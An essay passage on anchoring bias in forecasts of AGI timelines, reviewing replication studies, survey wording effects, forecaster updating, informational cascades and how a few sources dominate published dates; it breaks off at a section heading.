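Researchers have had more success replicating the anchoring effect than explaining it. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues tried to replicate 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. They included four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring questions, among them the population of Chicago and the height of Mount Everest, and the effect replicated consistently.

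The standardised effect size (the difference between the group averages divided by the spread of individual answers) was larger than in the original study, but the raw gap between the groups' answers was smaller on all four questions. This may be because the answers were less spread out, or because of how the original effect size was calculated. The replication also changed the task by telling people whether the true value was above or below the anchor, which is real information that a well-informed guesser might use too.

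Röseler and colleagues also found strong anchoring in the two studies that used the traditional format. Estimates of river lengths averaged 1,567 kilometres longer after high anchors than after low ones, a difference of 1.18 standard deviations. On three of the classic questions, the difference was about 0.67 standard deviations. But they found little or no anchoring when people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options, although the two-option study had only 60 participants. Across all four studies, the average correlation between anchor and answer was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.59. A survey that leaves a blank box for the year of AGI resembles the traditional format, in which anchoring is strongest.

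The evidence is weaker for numbers that people only see in passing. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) reported that copying out five pages of numbers could shift a later estimate, and Critcher and Gilovich (2008) reported that numbers in the surroundings could too. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated one of Critcher and Gilovich's experiments with a much larger sample and found no effect. So there is decent evidence that asking "Will AGI arrive before 2027?" would change a person's next answer, but not much evidence that glimpsing "2027" on a book cover would.

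The evidence is also mixed for prices. In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would pay the last two digits of their social security number, in dollars, for various products. Students with higher digits then named much higher maximum prices. Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects* quotes a later study by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, which found only very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. The researchers had rolled dice in front of the participants, so visible randomness may remove the effect. But Bahník's slot machine was just as visibly random and still shifted estimates of size.

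Anchoring effects seen in the laboratory can last long enough to matter outside it. Bahník cites one study in which a comparison with an anchor still affected estimates a week later, and another in which anchors still affected people's valuations of goods after eight weeks.

### Experts

Experts anchor too, though expertise may reduce the effect by narrowing the range of answers that seem plausible. In a 1987 study, Northcraft and Neale asked estate agents to value a real house after seeing its listing price. The actual listing price was $74,900, but the experimenters gave different agents figures from $65,900 to $83,900. Kahneman later put the agents' anchoring index at 41%, compared with 48% for business students with no experience of property. Some of the agents' reliance on the listing price may have been justified, because a listing price is normally evidence of a house's value.

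Englich, Mussweiler and Strack avoided this problem in 2006 by having German legal professionals roll dice, loaded to total 3 or 9, before sentencing a shoplifter in a fictional case. The average sentence was about five months for those who rolled 3 and about eight months for those who rolled 9, an index of about 0.5. The result is striking, but the participants weren't sentencing a real person, and their decisions weren't subject to appeal.

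The economists Sean Campbell and Steven Sharpe reported in 2009 that professional forecasts of monthly US economic figures were biased towards the figures from previous months. The bond market seemed to allow for this, since interest rates responded only to the part of each surprise that could not be predicted from the bias. Economic forecasters make this error even though they get a new result every month, while people who forecast AGI have never had a result to learn from.

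An anchor that changes an expert's estimate may not change what the expert does. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) noted that irrelevant numbers were known to bias estimates of health risk, but that little was known about their effect on choices such as whether to treat a patient. Similarly, a funder's median forecast for transformative AI could move from 2045 to 2035 without changing any of the funder's grants.

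### When moving towards the number is reasonable

The Bayesian objection is that people should move towards a number if it carries information. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) gives the example of asking whether Elvis Presley was older or younger than 75 when he died. A listener may reasonably suspect that the questioner chose 75 for a reason.

The sensible amount of movement depends on how far a person trusts each estimate. Suppose a reader's own date for AGI is m, with a standard deviation of s years, and the reader thinks a published date a has an error with a standard deviation of e years. If both follow the bell curve and their errors are independent, the reader's new estimate should be

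m + w(a − m), where w = s² / (s² + e²)

In the earlier example, the reader's move from 2045 to 2036 after seeing 2027 is therefore sensible if they trust their own date and the published one equally, which makes w = ½. If two groups of such readers see different dates, their answers will differ by w times the gap between the dates, so their anchoring index is w. The invented index of 0.39 could come from sensible readers if their standard deviation were 15 years for their own estimate and about 19 years for the published one.

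The objection doesn't apply to random anchors, because they carry no information. For them, e in the formula is infinitely large and w is zero, so any index above zero is an error. The wheel and slot machine studies therefore matter more than larger studies in which the anchor could be a hint.

Participants might still have thought that the experimenters picked the numbers deliberately. In 1999, Chapman and Johnson asked people who had used their social security numbers as anchors whether they had thought the anchor was informative. About 34% said they had, but the correlation between anchor and answer was only a quarter as strong among them as among the rest. Misplaced trust in the anchor is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

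Researchers can also detect bias when the anchor is informative, if they have enough outcomes to compare with the forecasts. Last month's economic figure is useful evidence, but Campbell and Sharpe used the predictable errors in forecasts to show that forecasters gave it too much weight. This check isn't possible for a single future event like the arrival of AGI.

Collins's main example is an experiment in which researchers described following a computer's advice as anchoring bias. They had told participants that an AI model was 85% accurate and chosen practice questions to match, but then reversed some of its predictions so that it was right only 58% of the time. Collins argues that participants were using the information they had, and that this isn't a bias even if it led to worse answers. Similarly, a reader who trusts an overconfident AI forecaster may be misled about the forecaster's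 record rather than anchored on the year.

### Warnings, incentives and considering the opposite

Telling people about anchoring does little to prevent it. Wilson and colleagues found that people had difficulty avoiding the effect even when warned. People can't learn from a warning how far the anchor has moved them or, in some cases, which way to correct.

Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, found that payment does help when people know which way to adjust. In their example, people guess how many hairs a buffalo has after seeing the number 500,000. Someone who guesses 520,000 and then learns that accuracy will be rewarded may worry about having adjusted the wrong way and move back towards the anchor. If the anchor is 10, people know the answer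 is higher, so a reward encourages them to adjust further.

Most people who see 2027 as a date for AGI can't be sure whether the true date is earlier or later. With less than a month left in 2026, someone who sees Musk's forecast of AGI by the end of that year can much more easily tell which way to adjust.

Asking people to argue against the anchor has worked better. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000), car experts valued a used car after hearing a suggested price that was either high or low. The suggestion had less influence on experts who first gave reasons why it might be wrong. The researchers based the technique on the theory of selective recall, which is now in doubt. The technique may work anyway, since listing counterarguments gives people more to consider, regardless of why the anchor influenced them.

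A reader of a 2027 forecast could do the same by listing reasons why AGI might take much longer, such as a shortage of training data outside software. However, a serious forecast isn't arbitrary like the prices suggested to the car experts. If it deserves some weight, a reader who lists only objections can easily give it too little. Collins points to an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people could change ten of a statistical model's forecasts, and their changes made the forecasts less accurate.

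## Signs of anchoring in forecasts about AI

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so researchers can't yet measure the error in forecasts of it. But they can ask similar people the same question in different ways and compare the dates they give. The answers often differ by decades, though anchoring is only one possible reason.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and asked for forecasts in two ways. Half the respondents gave the chance that AI would reach a milestone within fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 40. The other half gave the years by which that chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both kinds of answer are points on a curve of probability over time, so two random halves of a large sample should produce roughly the same curve.

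In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' forecasts differed depending on whether they were asked for probabilities or years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports when they expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who gave probabilities put a 50% chance of this 34 years away, while those who gave years put it only 17 years away. The published date of 2047 weights the two groups equally. The gap between the groups is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date had moved since the 2022 survey, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the surveys.

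The raw answers show the same pattern before any curve fitting. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers to each question. Among researchers who gave years, the medians were 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. Among those who gave probabilities, the medians were a 10% chance at 10 years and a 50% chance at 40 years, twice as long in both cases.

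The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same tendency. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* calls the evidence "modest" and adds that workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, also gave later dates when asked for probabilities. AI Impacts doesn't know which wording is more reliable. But when another group of researchers used both wordings in 2024 to ask when AI systems would have subjective experience, the answers didn't differ significantly, according to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025).

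Anchoring could produce the gap, because each wording contains different numbers. A list that runs to 40 years may make 20 years seem soon. But someone asked for the year with a 50% chance may instead name the year that seems most likely, which is usually earlier than the median. Others may be reluctant to give a high probability to something they have never seen. Either habit would create the same gap without anchoring.

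A better test would keep the wording and change only the years. If people who see 10, 20 and 100 years give a different probability for year 20 than people who see 10, 20 and 40, the list has influenced them. A 2019 survey came close to this by accident. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), one sample saw 10, 20 and 50 years and another saw 10, 20 and 40. But the researchers had recruited the samples separately, so any difference could reflect who was in them.

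### All tasks and all occupations

Questions about jobs produce an even larger gap. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. The table gives the dates by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% probability. The 2016 dates are based on the waits of 45 and 122 years reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

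| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

This is odd because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap.

The paper lists some differences between the two sets of questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. A respondent who has settled on 2090 for the hardest job has a late date in mind and might start from it. But that respondent also has a good reason to answer 2090 or later, since machines can't do all occupations until they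 can do the last one. The people who were asked about tasks may not have thought about the hard cases.

The instructions also differed, because only people who got the tasks question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have taken the automation of an occupation to mean that employers had adopted the machines, although they were told not to.

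Adamczewski found that the tasks date (2047) has been reported far more widely than the occupations date (2116). Combining the two questions, and using medians where the original analysis used means, gives 2073. A journalist could therefore take any of these three dates from the same survey.

### Percentages and odds

The largest wording effect concerns estimates of extinction risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast various catastrophes. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

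In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples, including a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller than before, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller.

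The examples look like anchors, since the new medians are close to the smallest example mentioned above, but the institute changed the format at the same time, which may also explain the new medians. People who want to say "very unlikely" may write 1% or 2% when asked for a percentage, because they rarely use smaller ones, and something like a lottery chance when asked for odds of "1 in X". An experiment could separate the effects of the examples and the format by giving some people the rare examples in percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and others the odds format with only common examples, such as the roll of a die.

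The institute didn't try the odds format on the tournament's own forecasters. They are more used to probabilities and many had already thought about the subject, so the effect would probably be smaller, but it could be far less than 750,000-fold and still be large. These forecasters did give inconsistent answers about AGI in a survey after the tournament. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that about 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, while about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, that is, by 2072. For the experts, the figures were about 36% and 61%.

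A forecaster who gives a small chance of transformative AI by an early year is also choosing between small percentages, so "5% by 2030" might be a considered estimate or might just mean "probably not".

### The dispute over the slowest scenario

In 2025 the institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Critics objected that even the slow one was fast. In it, AI could write a three-minute song as good as a major label's and do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes could make coffee and load the dishwasher. Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. One critic put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's abilities by 2030 at well under 0.1%.

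An expert who sees only those three options may come to think of the slow one as the least that could happen. The critics suspected that this had raised the panel's expectations.

A member of the institute's team replied that the instructions had asked experts to choose the scenario closest to their view, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that the panel could be trusted to understand this. The team had tested longer versions that described current abilities, but longer surveys tire people and make their answers worse. Some readers had even complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

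The institute made two corrections. It had originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow scenario 28%. It first agreed to add that these were the chances of each being the best match among the three scenarios. It then accepted a more basic criticism, that the experts hadn't given probabilities at all. The question had asked what share of the panel would pick each scenario in 2030. An expert who thinks rapid progress is 60% likely, and that everyone would recognize it if it happened, might reasonably predict that 100% of the panel will pick it. The corrected text, which also appears in *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

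Neither correction shows whether the menu influenced the experts. Testing that would require giving a second group of experts a slower set of scenarios, perhaps starting with one in which AI doesn't improve significantly on 2025. Progress in at least one field has since supported the institute's choice of fast scenarios. In its slow scenario, human researchers still made almost all genuine scientific breakthroughs, but in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI, to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Fast scenarios could have biased the experts and still made their answers more accurate, if the experts had been expecting too little progress to begin with.

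### Contact with other forecasters

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also discussed their dates in teams, refining their own forecasts and writing out their reasons in four stages over four months. One question was when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test with a judge who was trying to expose it as a machine. After these discussions, the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046.

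Hadshar reports that the spread of dates (standard deviation) fell by 38% among the superforecasters over the course of the tournament but rose by 35% among the AI experts. On a question about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed, the spread fell by 42% among superforecasters and rose by 207% among experts.

The superforecasters may have anchored on each other's dates. They may also have heard good arguments, or deferred to teammates who seemed to know more. Nobody can check a forecast for 2060 in time to pay for it, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. A superforecaster could therefore move towards the group's date to earn a better score without changing their mind.

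The experts' result is weak evidence that discussion makes forecasts diverge, because only nine of them answered the question about dates. If nine experts gave dates at five-year intervals from 2030 to 2070, and only the last expert then changed their date, to 2090, the standard deviation would rise by a third. Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question. The superforecasters' result deserves more weight because it comes from more than 30 people.

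### Slow updating

Forecasters can also anchor on their own previous forecast. If they do, they should move too little when new evidence comes in, and their later errors should be predictable from their revisions. The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko developed a test of this for economic forecasts, which fits the equation

outcome − new forecast = α + β(new forecast − old forecast) + noise

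Suppose a forecaster expects AI to score 40% on a test next year. New evidence supports 60%, but the forecaster only moves to 50%. If the outcome is 60%, a revision of 10 points has left an error of 10 points in the same direction, so β is 1. In general, a forecaster who moves a fraction G of the way leaves 1 − G of the gap, and

β = (1 − G)/G

Full updating gives a β of 0, and moving 80% of the way gives 0.25. A negative β means that forecasters overreact.

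A positive β shows that forecasts moved too little, but not why. Some forecasters may not have seen the news, and others may have sensibly doubted it, since one good result can be a fluke. A group's average can also move too slowly even when each member moves the right distance, because members hold different evidence and the group knows more than any one of them. Forecasters may also revise in small steps to avoid looking erratic.

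If AI progress speeds up, forecasters raise their forecasts for nearly every benchmark, and nearly every result still exceeds the new forecast. Because the same speed-up affects all the questions, twenty of them provide little more information than one.

Scoring of recent AI forecasts compares them with outcomes and mostly leaves out revisions. In October 2026, Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress, and gave examples of large misses. As a member of the institute's expert panel, Todd had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion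 in July. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem like those of the Millennium Prize.

Todd's explanation of the early misses sounds a lot like insufficient adjustment. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. But a halfway forecast is also reasonable when both trends seem equally likely, and a single outcome can't show whether Todd adjusted too little or weighed the trends sensibly. Todd also mentions a mistake unrelated to anchoring, which was expecting scores to rise by a steady number of points, when a rise from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as one from 2% to 4%.

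Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey with more mixed results. The website AI Digest had asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
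| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were about right on two measures, too low on three and too high on two. If they had anchored on old values, their forecasts would have been too low on every measure. However, they are a poor guide to whether AI researchers or the public update too slowly, because they were forecasting only a year ahead and were an unusual group, half of whom expected machines that could do every task by 2030.

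A more specific possible anchor is the $4.7 billion baseline that AI Digest supplied for the revenue question. It was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, and the same growth from the correct baseline would have given about $22 billion, closing 40% of the gap to the actual figure. The rest of the gap came from growth that hardly anyone expected. Even the 40% isn't clearly evidence of bias, since forecasters had good reason to trust the organisers' number.

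AI Digest also raised the SWE-bench baseline it gave respondents from 55% to 71.7% some weeks after the survey opened, to account for OpenAI's o3 model. Epoch AI noticed that some of the lower forecasts seemed to start from 55%. The change comes close to an experiment on anchoring, but people who answered later had also had time to hear about o3.

### Showing people a random date

A direct test of anchoring would give AI forecasters a randomly chosen date before asking for their own, but none of these surveys did so. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang did something similar with the public. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three messages forecasting job losses from transformative AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060.

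UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that showing people forecast dates up to 34 years apart did not meaningfully change when they expected the job losses to happen. This counts against the idea that any published date will pull people's estimates towards it. The implications for forecasters are less clear. Menon and Zhang presented the date as part of a message, whereas the classic experiments make people compare their answer with the anchor first. Members of the public may also pay less attention to a forecast than someone who is about to write their own.

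### Better ways to ask

Organisers of a survey or tournament can record each person's forecast date before showing them anyone else's. People may still anchor on the group afterwards, but the organisers will have independent answers and can see how far each person changed their date and in which direction. If the organisers also ask for a reason with every revision, they can check whether people changed their dates after a new argument or only after seeing other people's dates.

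Organisers should take similar care with the numbers they supply to forecasters. They could show half the forecasters a baseline or a set of scenarios, and show the rest a different set or none, to learn how much the material affected the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute has said it is building tests of framing into its expert panel. Forecasters should also be able to answer "never", which was not an option for people who gave years in the subjective-experience survey.

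Neither wording of the date question is known to be better, so it makes sense to use both and publish both results, as Grace and colleagues did with their 17 and 34 years. Adamczewski suggests summarizing the combined answer by saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103, rather than giving only the year with a 50% chance.

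## How timeline claims spread from a few sources

Most people who have a date in mind for AGI read it somewhere or heard it from someone who had, rather than working it out themselves. After a few retellings, the date can seem like common knowledge, even if only a handful of people ever estimated it.

### From an estimate to a colleague's remark

As a forecast spreads, the forecaster's own doubts are often the first thing lost. Lifland's personal median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than either of the methods behind *AI 2027* gave, because, as AI Futures Project later explained, the models might be flawed or leave something out. A reader who copied the date from a model got a forecast two or three years earlier than Lifland's own.

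Publicity then brought the scenario a large audience. Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited its website and 166,000 had watched the interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Kokotajlo also went on shows as different as The New York Times's *Hard Fork* and Glenn Beck's. People listening to a show can follow a date and the story behind it, but they can't inspect a model's inputs at the same time.

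News reports left out more. Soon after publication, the Chinese sites Sina Finance and The Paper ran an article that reduced the scenario to a list of dated events, including "July 2027: AGI is achieved". The list had no probabilities, though the article mentioned that some experts thought the forecast unscientific. Several Chinese pieces also said the 71-page report was 76 pages long, which suggests that some writers copied from one another. English-language newspapers made other mistakes when the team revised its dates.

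The last step is a remark between colleagues, such as "people are saying 2027". The listener hears a year without a range or a definition of the predicted event, and can't tell who made the forecast.

People who pick up a date this way, such as listeners who heard "2027" on a podcast in April 2025, may never hear that its authors have corrected it. Soon after publication, a reader named Peter Johnson objected that one of the two models assumed such strong acceleration that it would predict AGI within a few years from almost any starting point, even "a sloth with an abacus". The team conceded that it had built this part quickly, but defended the trend behind it and said it had relied more on the other model. Lifland told AXRP that Johnson's criticism was useful, and that Johnson had never written a big post about it. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for AGI later, partly because of corrections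 to the timelines model.

### Whom people say they follow

In October 2022, a short survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, asked people whom they deferred to on AI timelines. Anyone could take the survey, and 91 users of the forum and of LessWrong, a related site, did. They named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most, and could name themselves if they relied on their own view.

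"Myself" and Ajeya Cotra were the most common answers, each at least twice as frequent as any other. Kokotajlo, Karnofsky and the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list. The organisers also tried giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, but this hardly changed the results.

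There were probably fewer independent sources than names. The organisers put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's 2020 model in one Open Philanthropy group because they relied on similar assumptions. A respondent who named all three people could therefore have been relying mostly on one line of argument.

The survey's respondents were volunteers and probably weren't typical even of the two forums. Nobody asked them how far they deferred or why. Some may have claimed an independent view because it sounds better than admitting to a borrowed one. The survey also predates ChatGPT and *AI 2027*, so it can't show whom people follow now.

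One respondent later commented that they couldn't remember whether they had claimed an independent view, but thought they might have. On reflection, they said, their view depended heavily on the dates that Cotra and Kokotajlo had given, and "the vibes have trickled down to me". They would have given those forecasts less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time. This is closer to anchoring than to deference, because the respondent didn't think the influence was deserved.

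Other people's dates also influence professional forecasters, as apparently happened to Lifland in mid-2024 when he was exposed to people who expected AGI sooner. Cotra's change of date may have contributed to one of Lifland's earlier revisions. Kokotajlo moved his date from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and another researcher, Nikola Jurkovic, had been developing. Kokotajlo's date and Lifland's were therefore not independent, even though being persuaded by an argument is different from deferring to someone.

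### How sensible people can ignore their own evidence

A group can end up following its first two members even when everyone in it acts sensibly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes this as an *informational cascade*, which begins when a person does best to ignore their own evidence and copy earlier people.

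Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to plan for AGI before 2035. At first, they all think AGI is as likely to arrive before 2035 as after. Each has some private evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. They can see what earlier researchers decided but not why, and anyone who still finds both outcomes equally likely tosses a coin.

1. The first researcher's evidence points to early arrival, so the first researcher plans for that.
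2. The second researcher's evidence also points to early arrival, and leads to the same choice. Had it pointed to late arrival, the two pieces of evidence would have cancelled out and the second researcher would have tossed a coin.
3. The third researcher's evidence points to late arrival. But two people have already chosen early. Even allowing for the possible coin toss, the chance of early arrival is now about 57%, so the third researcher plans for it too.
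4. The fourth researcher realises that the third would have chosen early regardless, and so learns nothing from that choice. This leaves the fourth in exactly the third's position, and everyone afterwards does the same.

A hundred researchers could now be planning for early AGI on the evidence of two. If p is the accuracy of each person's evidence, the chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is

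(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

At p = 0.7, the crowd is wrong about 25% of the time, barely better than the 30% for one researcher working alone. If 21 researchers had instead pooled their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than 3% of the time.

In this model, it makes sense for each person to defer to the others, even though doing so wastes most of what the group knows. This isn't coordination, because nobody gains anything by agreeing.

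The cascade model depends on people seeing others' choices but not the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if people could see the evidence, a long enough run of contrary findings would reverse the group's choice. AI forecasters often publish their reasons and ranges, and a stated probability of 57% conveys much more than the word "early". A cascade is therefore more plausible in conversation, where people tend to sort one another into "short timelines" and "long timelines", than among forecasters who read each other's models.

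Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on so little evidence that a modest piece of public news can reverse them. Forecasts of AGI have reversed together. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts 15 forecasts that their makers had revised at least once. Most moved earlier between 2023 and the start of 2025. During 2025 several moved later, and only Benjamin Todd's moved earlier. Every forecast revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

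That pattern would fit either a cascade breaking and re-forming or well-informed people reacting separately to the same news, and the chart doesn't show which happened. Four of the 15 forecasts come from people at the AI Futures Project. A companion post, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), warns that the forecasters used different definitions of AGI and that the chart rounds their forecasts to four dates.

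### Counting the same estimate twice

Suppose a reader thinks AGI is as likely to come before 2035 as after it, and two colleagues each put the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of before. If the colleagues also started from even odds and have separate evidence, the reader should multiply their odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%. If both got their odds from the same podcast, the reader should settle on 3 to 1, or 75%. The reader can't tell which answer is right without knowing where the colleagues' odds came from.

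The same problem arises with averages. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. The simplest case has n equally reliable estimates, each with error variance σ², where the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

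m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Number of estimates | Worth at ρ = 0 | Worth at ρ = 0.2 | Worth at ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.6, 20 estimates carry about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and going from 20 to 100 adds almost nothing. The equivalent number of independent estimates can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.67 here. If each estimate has a typical error of ten years, somebody who treats the 20 as independent will expect their average to be off by about 2.2 years, when its typical error is about 7.9 years.

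Nobody knows ρ for AI timelines, because it describes the errors forecasters share, and those can't be observed until AGI arrives. Forecasters who agree because they are all correct have no such errors.

There are reasons to suspect that ρ is well above zero. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few independent models or modellers, and that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. But they also report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, which would be surprising if everyone were just repeating a few sources.

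They trust the general trend more because surveys, prediction sites and models based on computing power are independent methods, and all have moved towards earlier dates. But some of the same people contribute to more than one of these sources. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for instance, had both entered forecasts on Metaculus by 2020.

### Who gets heard

Shared errors matter more if they are in the same direction. People who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to go into the field, and those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on AGI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* analyzed older predictions and found that the median AGI researcher gave a date about two decades earlier than the median for other AI researchers. The gap between AI researchers and everyone else seemed to be several decades more, though those samples were small.

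Selection distorts the public record only if some groups make more than their share of predictions. AI or AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 statements since 2000 in that dataset. AI Impacts concluded that the published record was probably too early, by something on the order of decades, but acknowledged that the researchers might have known more.

Recent evidence fits that second explanation at least as well. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave median dates for AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The public's median was 2037 and the experts' was 2030, which fits the theory that insiders are optimistic. But superforecasters, who were not selected for enthusiasm about AI, gave 2028. Lifland's history also suggests caution about discounting insiders' dates. In 2021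 Lifland discounted the dates of people in AI and AI safety because the field attracts people with short timelines. A year later Lifland had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks and moved to a date ten years earlier.

Company leaders also have a commercial interest. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that they present AGI as both near and distant. Near dates support calls for fast investment and light regulation, while distant ones let leaders keep promising AGI if it doesn't arrive soon. Altman's remark in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away can serve both purposes, since 2,000 days would end in March 2030 and 5,000 in June 2038. Claims made by people with a commercial interest can still be true, but that interest is a reason to look for support from people without one. Such support can be hard to find because investors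 who believe an executive's date put money into AI, and analysts may then cite the investment as separate evidence that AGI is near.

Officials and journalists often go to the same people. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), policy leaders have tended to defer to an overlapping group of computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers, and the European Commission has similarly relied on company leaders. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) covers 12,000 articles that leading outlets in 37 markets published during 2025. Altman had 33% of the coverage of AI leaders and Musk had 27%. In 2018, a third of the British articles in the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* already relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics.

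These figures cover AI news in general. Nobody seems to have tracked how often the press repeats each AGI date or who each date came from. Carma's figures also suggest that an early date isn't enough to win attention, because Amodei, who has given some of the earliest dates, had only 4% of the coverage.

The evidence that precise dates attract attention comes mostly from *AI 2027*. Its reception was at about the 90th percentile of what Lifland had expected. When the team invited sceptics to bet against it, most of the offers were about whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. Lifland was disappointed that few people wrote good alternative scenarios. One of the first still had the year in its title, "An Optimistic 2027 Timeline", although in it a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the explosion into the next decade. This evidence doesn't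 isolate the effect of the date, because the scenario was also vivid, well written and by a forecaster with a good record.

The best reason to listen to insiders is that they have seen information other people haven't. Sarma and colleagues accept that companies hold the most informative data on how much AI speeds up AI research, such as internal productivity figures. They add that the public mostly has to rely on statements from company researchers, who have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution. Outsiders can sometimes check these statements, as METR did when it studied Anthropic and found a marked acceleration. An insider's forecast date can therefore deserve extra weight. But five people at one company have mostly seen the same private data, so their five dates together should count for little more than one.

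### Saying whom one defers to

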